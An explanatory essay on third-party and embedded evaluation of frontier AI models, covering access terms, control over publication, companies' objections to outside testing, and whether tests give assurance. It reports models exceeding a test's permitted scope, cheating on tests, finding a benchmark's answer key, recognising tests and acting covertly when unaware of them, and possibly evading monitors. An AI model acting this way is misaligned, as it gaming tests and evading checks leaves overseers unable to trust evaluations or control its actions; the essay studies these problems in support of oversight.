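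But OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact "intellectual property and other non-public information", a much broader category than the critical interests listed in the letter. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators, learning about risks from models the public cannot test. The board committee will see those results, but the public will have to rely on what the committee does with them.

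Retaliation is harder to assess because much of the protection against it is indirect. OpenAI cannot punish Transluce by cutting its fee if it pays none, and Transluce can complain to the board committee. But OpenAI decides on each request for more access, and the two have yet to settle the details of a larger assessment planned for early 2027. A company that disliked the first report could offer less access for the second. Transluce also announced no specific protection against lawsuits.

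OpenAI's program falls furthest short on access. Transluce, whose pilot lasts six weeks from early December, says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo has six people for four months, under what it calls "scoped rules of access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

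Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for proof in the records it has, but not in the engineers' messages. If it found none and OpenAI declined to confirm this, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said. There is a reasonable case for checking remarks before publication, since an engineer can be mistaken, but the arrangement gives OpenAI a good deal of control over the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

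OpenAI also has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, during which an evaluator must wait before taking certain other work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends these periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors, so that nobody goes easy on a future employer. Charnock and colleagues suggest them as a way to keep evaluators from carrying trade secrets elsewhere. Long waits to protect trade secrets could shrink an already small pool of evaluators, which would reduce the variety of views that the Forum wants.

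OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. The company said evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

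It is fair to call this pilot a beginning, and no law required OpenAI to run it. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and its choice of evaluators for that reason, but says it does not meet Altman's promise, and the pilot's terms support him. The limits may also affect the results. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

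### What Anthropic has settled

In mid-October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with a more commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

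Accenture's role is the most disputed. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in their confidence in the technology.

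Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is candid about this, but the conflict of interest remains.

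### Who decides what the public learns

Both companies promised evaluators freedom to publish before agreeing on what this meant. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals, and were discussing whether to have employees watch embedded teams at work and to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

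*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the sources' account that until at least October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that reports by firms new to its models need its approval for now. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

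Both replies leave room for dispute over what counts as confidential. Reuters quotes no example, but a source with knowledge of earlier dealings said that evaluators can need some of the same information that companies consider valuable to judge a model's risk. The way a company trains a model, for instance, might be both its best trade secret and the reason the model deceives people. A company with the right to remove secrets could then remove the evidence too, even without intending to hide a bad result.

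Earlier work with deep access involved a similar compromise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR could publish an overall assessment that no outsider could have written, but readers could not check all the evidence behind it.

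What employees may tell evaluators is also contentious. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers accused of sharing information with METR. Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the firings as evidence that self-policing is dangerous in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*.

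A company needs to be able to stop employees from sharing confidential material without permission, and the accusation alone does not show what these researchers shared or whether they had permission. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees are likely to be more guarded with evaluators after seeing colleagues lose their jobs. The Forum's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them, who also need protection if evaluators are to rely on candid interviews.

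### Rules that create demand for auditors

Outside review has been voluntary, but new rules are beginning to require it. Illinois' SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements. This audit is narrower than an assessment of whether a model is safe, since a company could pass by keeping every promise in a weak framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in one respect, because companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

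Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cites the pledge in announcing METR's access, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its pilot as part of keeping its commitments under the accord.

A rapid rise in demand favors firms that are ready to start, which could be experienced evaluators such as METR or large consultancies with staff to spare. It also leaves little time to build the independent funding and shared standards that the companies themselves say are missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that growing too quickly could turn audits into a checkbox exercise.

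### Can an evaluator be independent of a company that chose it?

The main objection to this model is that an evaluator chosen by the company depends on it. The company may pay the evaluator, and it usually controls access, approves the evaluator's staff and decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Even an honest evaluator might choose a less awkward question or accept a redaction to preserve the relationship, and be able to justify each decision.

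The evaluators may also be too alike. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long been concerned about AI catastrophes. These ties don't show that their findings are wrong, but evaluators with similar worries may all test whether a model deceives its developers and overlook whether it gives bad medical advice. Longpre and colleagues made the same objection to companies choosing testers who share the company's outlook.

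Supporters reply that an evaluator can refuse payment, as Transluce has done, and that a company can embed organizations that disagree, so that no single evaluator's leniency decides the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contracts and compulsory disclosure of financial ties, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a friendly auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the nonprofit body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work, and the government would approve its standards.

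Refusing payment is the simplest of these and already works for a small pilot, but somebody must still pay the evaluators' salaries. It also doesn't secure access, which only the company can give. Publishing the terms helps readers recognize a weak assessment but doesn't make it stronger. An accreditation body could do more, because auditors who went easy on a client would risk losing their accreditation, but no such body exists yet for AI. Even under the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor, so the law creates demand for audits but leaves auditors dependent on the companies they audit.

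There is some evidence that evaluators with close ties to a company can still publish uncomfortable findings. In November 2026, a METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. METR had worked with Anthropic for over a year by then. One example cannot show how often findings go unpublished, but it counts against the view that evaluators chosen by a company will always protect it.

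### What room this leaves for universities

The Forum's letter describes embedded evaluation as a complement to other oversight, including "broader forms of access for independent researchers". Transluce takes the same view and says it will support efforts to expand access for others. So the evaluators with the best access do not claim that this access makes academic testing unnecessary.

Few academics are likely to get that access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has named a university as an embedded evaluator. The letter's conditions don't exclude universities, but the practical demands suit specialist organizations better. Embedded staff may have to spend months in a company's office, leave their data there and accept limits on what they publish. A doctoral student who cannot publish results about an internal model may have little to put in a thesis. A ban on working with two companies at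 once would also be awkward for a professor whose research compares their models.

Professors can still join as individuals. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends subcontracting and consortia when one organization lacks the necessary expertise, which could bring in a psychiatrist or a specialist in election law for part of an assessment. Universities could also help develop the methods needed for the higher assurance levels, or study the quality of audits. The paper calls for companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund this work. It also recommends targeted safe harbors for good-faith safety research, so it does not treat the two approaches as rivals.

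Another advantage of academic studies of released models is that others can repeat them, as happened with the ChatGPT Health study. Few people will be able to repeat the work behind a redacted report on a model they cannot use. But Transluce's public findings will concern released models, so university researchers could retest at least some of those findings without asking OpenAI for on-site access.

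## The companies' case for limits on access

Anyone with an account can retest a released model, but deeper access needs the company's consent. Companies rarely object to outside testing itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that testers should get "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect it. Similarly, OpenAI by default gives assessors models that are meant for the public or ready for production, and provides deeper access only when a test requires it.

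Both policies put the burden of proof on the tester, which is a reasonable starting point for a company's most sensitive files. Both also concern assessors the company has invited. Some of the reasons behind them apply to university labs much better than others.

### Trade secrets and stolen models

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are expensive to produce and fit into files that someone can copy. A rival with the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and a criminal could remove its safeguards. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish such theft from "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model. Someone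 can also use distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers.

One well-known leak began with researchers. In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame inadequate protections. The leak is the best evidence for the companies' fear, but it only counts against handing over the weights, because researchers who use a model through a company's servers never receive them.

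Distillation has happened on a much larger scale, mostly through commercial channels. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* describes a joint advisory that the three American agencies issued on September 8, 2026. According to the agencies, several companies used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They sent the requests through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers and gray-market proxies, and spread the traffic over many accounts. None of this required academic access, so a company gains almost no protection by refusing a university the same queries it sells to the public.

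The objection is stronger for gray-box access, because the probabilities behind an answer reveal more about a model than the answer alone. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who extracted part of a commercial model. The probabilities that labs ask for therefore have real commercial value. But companies know about this weakness because researchers looked for it and published their findings.

### Research as a cover for misuse

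Some tests need a model with fewer safeguards, because a refusal can hide what the model can do. Such a version is more useful to criminals than the public product, so they have a reason to pose as academics.

RUSI's catalogue of incidents includes nobody who posed as an academic to obtain research access. Hurel and colleagues' main example is a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool, to automate attacks that may have affected at least 17 organizations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a closer case, in which banned ChatGPT accounts had promoted a self-described "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. Scholarly fronts clearly exist, but those accounts were publicizing the institute rather than seeking research access.

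A university lab is also easier to check than most customers, because its members have public records and an employer who can answer for them. It is hard to see why a company should trust them less than an unknown paying customer when the model has its normal safeguards. It is fair to vet researchers before giving them a model that will answer anything, but few academic projects need such a model.

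The evidence is better for accidents by honest testers. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had exceeded the limits of two outside cybersecurity tests. In one, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given models live internet access, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and told them to attack a simulated network. The institute later identified 19 events outside the permitted scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened accounts with outside services and reused an access token that another company's model had left exposed. The rest involved the other company's models. The institute detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

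The second case happened at Irregular, a firm that specializes in such tests. A configuration error connected its test environment to the internet, and a model broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

Both testers were experienced and already had the company's trust, so vetting alone does not prevent this sort of accident. A university lab without constant monitoring might have taken longer than three days to notice. That risk justifies strict security for anyone who runs attack exercises on a model with lowered safeguards, but not for a psychiatrist who sends a chatbot written cases. OpenAI responded by reviewing how it handles isolation, internet access and rules for stopping a test, and said it wanted to preserve rigorous outside evaluation.

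### Publishing before a fix exists

An attacker can copy a published method on the day it appears, while the company may need weeks to respond. The company can add a filter fairly quickly, but the filter may also block harmless requests. Retraining the model takes longer and can disturb its other behavior. Until one of these works, every user remains exposed. The Forum similarly warns that a detailed description of a company's safeguards could help people get past them.

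On September 22, 2026, OpenAI set out principles that, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), would give developers time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions. OpenAI also tells other companies about weaknesses it discovers in their software, under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

Deciding which findings should wait, and for how long, is harder. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider extract private files. Publishing the details before the flaw was fixed would have helped thieves. But delaying the Mount Sinai team's asthma finding by 90 days would have protected OpenAI's reputation more than anyone's safety.

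For the many findings that fall in between, a tester can announce that a flaw exists and how serious it is while withholding the method. The company's time to fix the flaw also needs a deadline, because without one the company can postpone bad news indefinitely. Some flaws may have no complete fix, and users most need to know about those because their only protection may be to stop relying on the model for the affected task.

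### Staff time

The Frontier Model Forum says that fully replicating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power. It adds that few outside organizations can do rigorous and secure work, and that the quality of their methods varies. A thorough review also requires reviewers to talk repeatedly with the people who built the system.

OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous gpt-oss, its open-weight model, could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. It judged that few organizations outside the major AI companies had the infrastructure and expertise to run the necessary experiments, so it ran them itself. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors and collecting their recommendations. It changed the experiments in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others. This saved the assessors from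 repeating costly experiments, but they were commenting on experiments OpenAI had chosen.

The work involved for a company depends heavily on how many people it has to help. If 200 university labs each needed ten hours of an engineer's time, the total would be 2,000 hours, or roughly one person's working year. A leading developer could easily pay for that, but the hours would come from the few people who understand the system, who may also be responsible for fixing its safety problems.

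Most academic testing requires no help from the company, because researchers can open an account and work from the public documentation. For deeper work, a company could build one research interface for everyone and let universities screen the applicants, as the safe harbor proposal suggests. Someone would still have to read the researchers' reports, but a company that wants to fix its product has to do that anyway.

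### Delays to release

Delay is the least documented of the objections, because neither the Forum's report nor OpenAI's 2025 account gives it as a reason for limiting access. A company would still have reason to worry that a rival could release first while outsiders test its model, since the final version may be ready only shortly before launch. Testing an earlier version avoids the wait, but that version may behave differently from the released one.

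Academic testing after launch does not delay a release. Evaluators who start earlier can work while training continues, and Constantin reports that OpenAI plans to open its models to outside scrutiny at an earlier stage. Someone must then check whether late changes to the model altered the results, but this takes much less time than testing from scratch. Testing before launch is meant to delay a release if it finds a serious danger.

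The Forum also concedes that the most dangerous attacks may be discovered only after release, when many different adversaries try the system. This weakens the case for a long delay before launch and supports giving a wide range of researchers good access afterwards.

### Safeguards and what they protect

Hurel and colleagues want protections that fit the threat, and they do not conclude that companies should keep researchers out. Most of the protections they list are familiar from computer security.

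The most useful option for universities is structured access, in which the weights never leave the company's servers. A researcher sends an instruction, such as a request to train a copy of the model on a set of examples. The company's system checks that the researcher has permission, carries out the instruction and returns only the result. This would prevent a leak like Meta's but not distillation, so the company also needs to limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns.

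A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a program can use encrypted data without other software being able to read it. It could let researchers analyze a model's weights directly without being able to copy them. In principle, it can also protect the researchers by hiding their test questions from the company. A locked on-site room with the company's own machines provides some of the same protection. Transluce's staff will work in such a room at OpenAI.

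Another safeguard is the rule of least privilege, under which an account gives access only to what the test requires and expires when the work ends. Hurel and colleagues show why this matters with a theft in 2025. Attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce systems, and used the access those companies had granted to Drift to take large amounts of customer data. Audit trails, which record what each user did, help a company detect such a theft and work out what was taken.

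Technical controls can't make a researcher forget what they have seen, so companies also use confidentiality agreements. One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts ends confidentiality for most information after two years but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. The time limit is a real concession, but its value depends on how broadly the company defines a trade secret, since the details of training could count as one for many years.

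### A fine-tuning request, worked through

RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix combines these threats and types of access in one table. It came out of three workshops in late 2025 and further consultations, with 39 experts in all, some of them from AI companies. Google supported the project. For each type of access, the matrix gives a rating for each risk:

- **High:** the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it.
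- **Medium:** the access makes the harm noticeably easier but is not the main route.
- **Low:** the access contributes only indirectly.

Hospitals may want to fine-tune a commercial AI model on their own records, and a university lab that studies medical AI might want to test whether this weakens the model's safeguards. The lab would ask the developer for permission to fine-tune a copy and compare its answers before and after. In RUSI's scheme, fine-tuning counts as "write" access to the model's internals, at the middle of three access levels.

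| Risk | Rating | What could happen here | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Someone copies the altered model | Keep the weights on the company's servers |
| Model manipulation | High | Bad training data adds a hidden flaw | Use a separate copy that no customer can reach |
| Safety bypass | High | The model stops refusing harmful requests | Fine-tune in an isolated system for a limited period |
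| Weaponization | High | Someone uses the weakened model to cause harm | Vet the lab and require prompt reports of dangerous abilities |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | A student posts sensitive material by mistake | Train the team and agree how to report incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | A thief logs in as a researcher | Require hardware security keys |
| Lingering access | High | An account still works after a student leaves | Make accounts expire automatically |

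Hurel and colleagues do not rate capability reconstruction in this row. They also list no safeguards specifically for manipulation, so the separate copy is an inference from their advice to isolate fine-tuning.

The row's four high ratings might lead a cautious company to refuse, but the row covers everything from fine-tuning to full control over the weights, and this lab wants only the milder end of that range. Manipulation is most dangerous when other people later use the altered model. If the company keeps the lab's copy separate and deletes it afterwards, a hidden flaw in that copy can't hurt anyone. Automatic expiry largely prevents access from lingering.

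The company can't remove the risk of safety bypass without removing the experiment, because bypass is what the lab wants to measure. But it can limit what the weakened copy can do by keeping it off the internet and giving it to named researchers for a few weeks. The lab's request looks reasonable on those terms, and refusing it would make even less sense if the company already sells fine-tuning to hospitals.

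The matrix alone cannot settle such a request, because its ratings cover how much a type of access would help an attacker but not how likely this lab is to attack or how much the public would gain from the study. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect to revise them. They also give ordinary querying a high rating for safety bypass, yet companies sell that access to almost anyone. A high rating is therefore a reason to add protection, but it is not a good reason to refuse access on its own.

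### What the safeguards cost

Hurel and colleagues assign the technical controls to developers but expect testers to share responsibility for most of the procedures and contracts. A university would need people to run security training and negotiate the agreement, and a plan for reporting a breach. A large institute probably has these people, but a professor with two doctoral students probably has to borrow them from the university's legal and computing departments, which may take months.

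Someone has to set up an enclave's sealed environment, confirm that it is running the right software and keep it up to date. Researchers may have to rewrite their tools to run inside it, and faults are harder to diagnose when nobody can look directly at the data. For a study that needs only text answers, an enclave would protect very little in return for this work.

On-site testing favors groups that can send people. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI amounts to two person-years of work, more than most university labs could spare even if the company paid for the desks. A group in Nairobi would also face travel, housing and visa costs that one in San Francisco would not. If companies made on-site work the standard for all deeper testing, testers would come from a small number of wealthy organizations, however fair the application process was.

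A company that keeps audit trails to catch thieves can also use them to see which questions researchers are asking, weeks before publication. It could then fix those answers and leave the wider weakness in place. OpenAI has agreed not to retain assessors' data where a test required it. This protects the questions but leaves less of a record to investigate if something goes wrong. As a compromise, the researcher's university could hold the full log and release it only after a suspected breach.

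## The case that outside tests give little assurance

A company that fixed only the answers researchers were checking would do well on their next test, but its model would be no safer for anyone else. Gasser et al. (2026) describe a similar problem across the industry, in which models get better at passing tests as companies learn what evaluators look for, but don't necessarily become safer. Skeptics conclude that a good result proves little, regardless of who ran the test or how much access they had.

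This doubt predates the push for embedded evaluators. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed recent industry exercises and surveyed the research literature. They found red teaming potentially valuable, but said that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They also wrote a list of questions to help people plan better exercises.

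Brookings warned on September 24, 2026 that access is not evidence, twelve days after Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. A week before the warning, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American) that there was no standard for a rigorous audit. OpenAI later told NPR that there was no standard for embedded evaluation either. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR, thought that plans to test models for danger might depend on safety tests that did not yet exist, according to TIME.

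### Finding no failure

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research. GPT-5 and three Claude models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Each task, such as preparing data to change another model's behavior, gave the model a chance to do poor work on purpose. An AI grader flagged some transcripts, but people reviewed a sample of these and found that every one was a false alarm.

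The institute described this as initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage, and the results could hardly support a stronger claim. A model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or only after some trigger the testers never supplied. Running the same scenarios thousands more times would put a tighter limit on how often the model fails in them, but wouldn't show how it behaves in situations nobody thought to test.

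A model can also spoil a test by cheating on it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. METR (2026), which tested that model before its release, points out that such tests cannot show whether further training is only teaching models to evade the company's monitors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that models now exploit loopholes in tests more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release (a false negative).

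This is a strong argument against certifying a model as safe, but a much weaker one against testing to find failures, which is the aim of most academic stress-testing.

### Testing the wrong thing

A test is valid to the extent that it measures what its makers claim. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, published by the research group FAR.AI, cites the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, when Anthropic presented a score of 87 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, as evidence of "graduate level reasoning". Other developers make the same inference. But a graduate student also has to choose a problem worth studying and notice when an experiment has gone wrong, which a question-and-answer test does not require.

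Stanford HAI's guide *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the paper the guide is based on, says that the wider the gap between test and claim, the stronger that evidence has to be.

Poor validity can exaggerate a danger as easily as hide one. For example, the four emergency cases in the ChatGPT Health study are weak evidence for a claim that the product misses half of all emergencies, especially since other models' results on those cases changed so much with the format.

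Even small changes in wording can affect test results. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK institute's work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Its results differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their message as a question.

Anthropic reported a more dramatic case in March 2026. During BrowseComp, a test of how well models research difficult questions on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that the questions looked like a benchmark, identified it, found the answer key and used it. Doing this takes considerable research skill, but not the skill the test was supposed to measure.

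Researchers inside companies accept much of this criticism. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) was written by a group that includes academics and staff from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. It says that the fixed benchmarks in common use have validity problems and that improvising a new test for each case rarely scales. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues, 2026) argues that many existing methods are poorly suited to AI agents that act on their own over long periods.

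Academics can partly address this by making narrower claims and publishing their prompts. Other researchers can then test whether a result holds when the format changes, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is the most troubling of these problems because better models tend to be better at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models, eight of them commercial, whether 746 transcripts came from tests (413) or real use (333). Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, and its score for that transcript was the share of its answers that were "test".

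The researchers summarized the scores with a measure called AUROC. Suppose they draw one test transcript and one real transcript at random:

AUROC = probability that the test transcript scores higher + ½ × probability of a tie

The 12 models that Li and colleagues tested scored from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts with a similar method and found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how fast models are improving.

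These studies asked the models directly, but a model that can spot a test when asked may never think of it unprompted, so researchers also count how often models raise the possibility themselves. In the UK institute's sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said that it might be in a test in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7 and 17.1 percent.

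The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found remarks about being tested in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the drop was ambiguous, since a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has looked for signs of this unspoken recognition in Claude's internal activity. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, it found them in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

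How often a model remarks on a test evidently depends a lot on the test, and some tests rarely prompt such remarks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of how models exploit loopholes in tasks, reports an extremely low rate. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

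Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo, which Vishwarupe and colleagues summarize, provide the best evidence that it can. The model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning.

In August 2026, Transluce found a related effect when it gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, though models were often more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned this in their reasoning, but newer ones did not.

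Other findings are less alarming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found little change in behavior when models remarked that they were in a test. It also cites research suggesting that the ability to recognize a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently. The effect of test recognition therefore has to be measured for each model and each kind of behavior, because no single correction applies to every safety score.

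It could still be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential, or ED, as the rate of a behavior in tests minus its rate in real use. It follows that:

rate in real use = rate in tests − ED

In a hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests and the acceptable limit is 10 percent. If it schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in real use, the real rate is 25 percent, so the model passes the test even though it exceeds the limit in use. Averaging more runs of the same test would only make the 5 percent estimate more precise.

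*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model too often mentioned that it might be in a test. That was honest, but not very useful to anyone deciding whether to release the model.

More realistic tests can help. The UK institute closely imitated Claude Code and compared the simulated sessions with its own staff's real ones. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model identified the simulation only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked like tests, partly because the tasks were unusual. But if the model were just as likely to mistake a real task of that kind for a test, the simulation would still be a fair guide to its behaviour in real use.

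Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample models when the models do not expect it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, and an evaluator who has both random samples and simulations would do well to use them together. Most academics have only simulations, but they can at least make the prompts look natural, for example by writing a medical question as a worried patient would and not requiring a letter as the answer.

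### What a failure proves

A single confirmed failure disproves the claim that a model never fails in that way, though no number of passes could prove that claim. Evaluation awareness does little to weaken this evidence, because a model that gives dangerous advice during a test is capable of giving it, whether or not it detected the test. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that evaluation awareness weakens claims about how often a model does something, but not claims about what it can do. By this reasoning, the Mount Sinai team's result still shows that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health could tell someone with a severe asthma attack that the emergency department could wait.

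This reply has limited force because companies rarely promise that a model never fails. They are more likely to say that failures are rare, and one failure doesn't contradict that. A failure in a contrived simulation also doesn't always show that anyone is in danger. The model may have misbehaved because it detected that the simulation wasn't real.

Repetition by different groups helps with claims about how often a model behaves a certain way. If one team uses multiple-choice answers, another uses patients' own words and a third works in Kiswahili, they are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, partly to expose the models to unfamiliar scenarios. Agreement among teams is most useful when their tests look different from one another. It is less reassuring if a model recognizes all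 the tests, because that recognition skews every result in the same direction.

In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim concedes that developers train toward known tests, which makes models very difficult to compare, but denies that this makes the results meaningless. The UK AI Security Institute says outside tests also encourage companies to try harder on safety.

Most of the skeptics' case applies equally to a company's own tests. Its safety team cannot prove that a model has no hidden failures either, and can just as easily measure the wrong thing. In the report it published with GPT-6 Astra, known as a system card, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits its own alignment results. Companies do have better material for realistic tests. No university could match OpenAI's simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding tool, Codex.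 But anyone who rejects outside testing because it cannot prove safety should be equally unwilling to rely on the company's own assurances.

### Outside testers as cover

One risk particular to outside testing is that the testers' reputation can make a product look more thoroughly examined than it was. OpenAI says it invites outside experts partly to "foster trust" in its tests and safeguards, which is reasonable if the tests deserve that trust. But Axios reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days to study a model before its release, and often shared a single connection whose usage limits prevented large tests. Customers who read that outside experts tested the model may not know about these constraints.

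Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that companies use evaluations as marketing and offer them as tools of governance, while both sides of the debate over regulation cite them as evidence. A favorable report can therefore help both to sell a model and to discourage a law. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) makes a similar complaint about government reviews that cannot stop a release.

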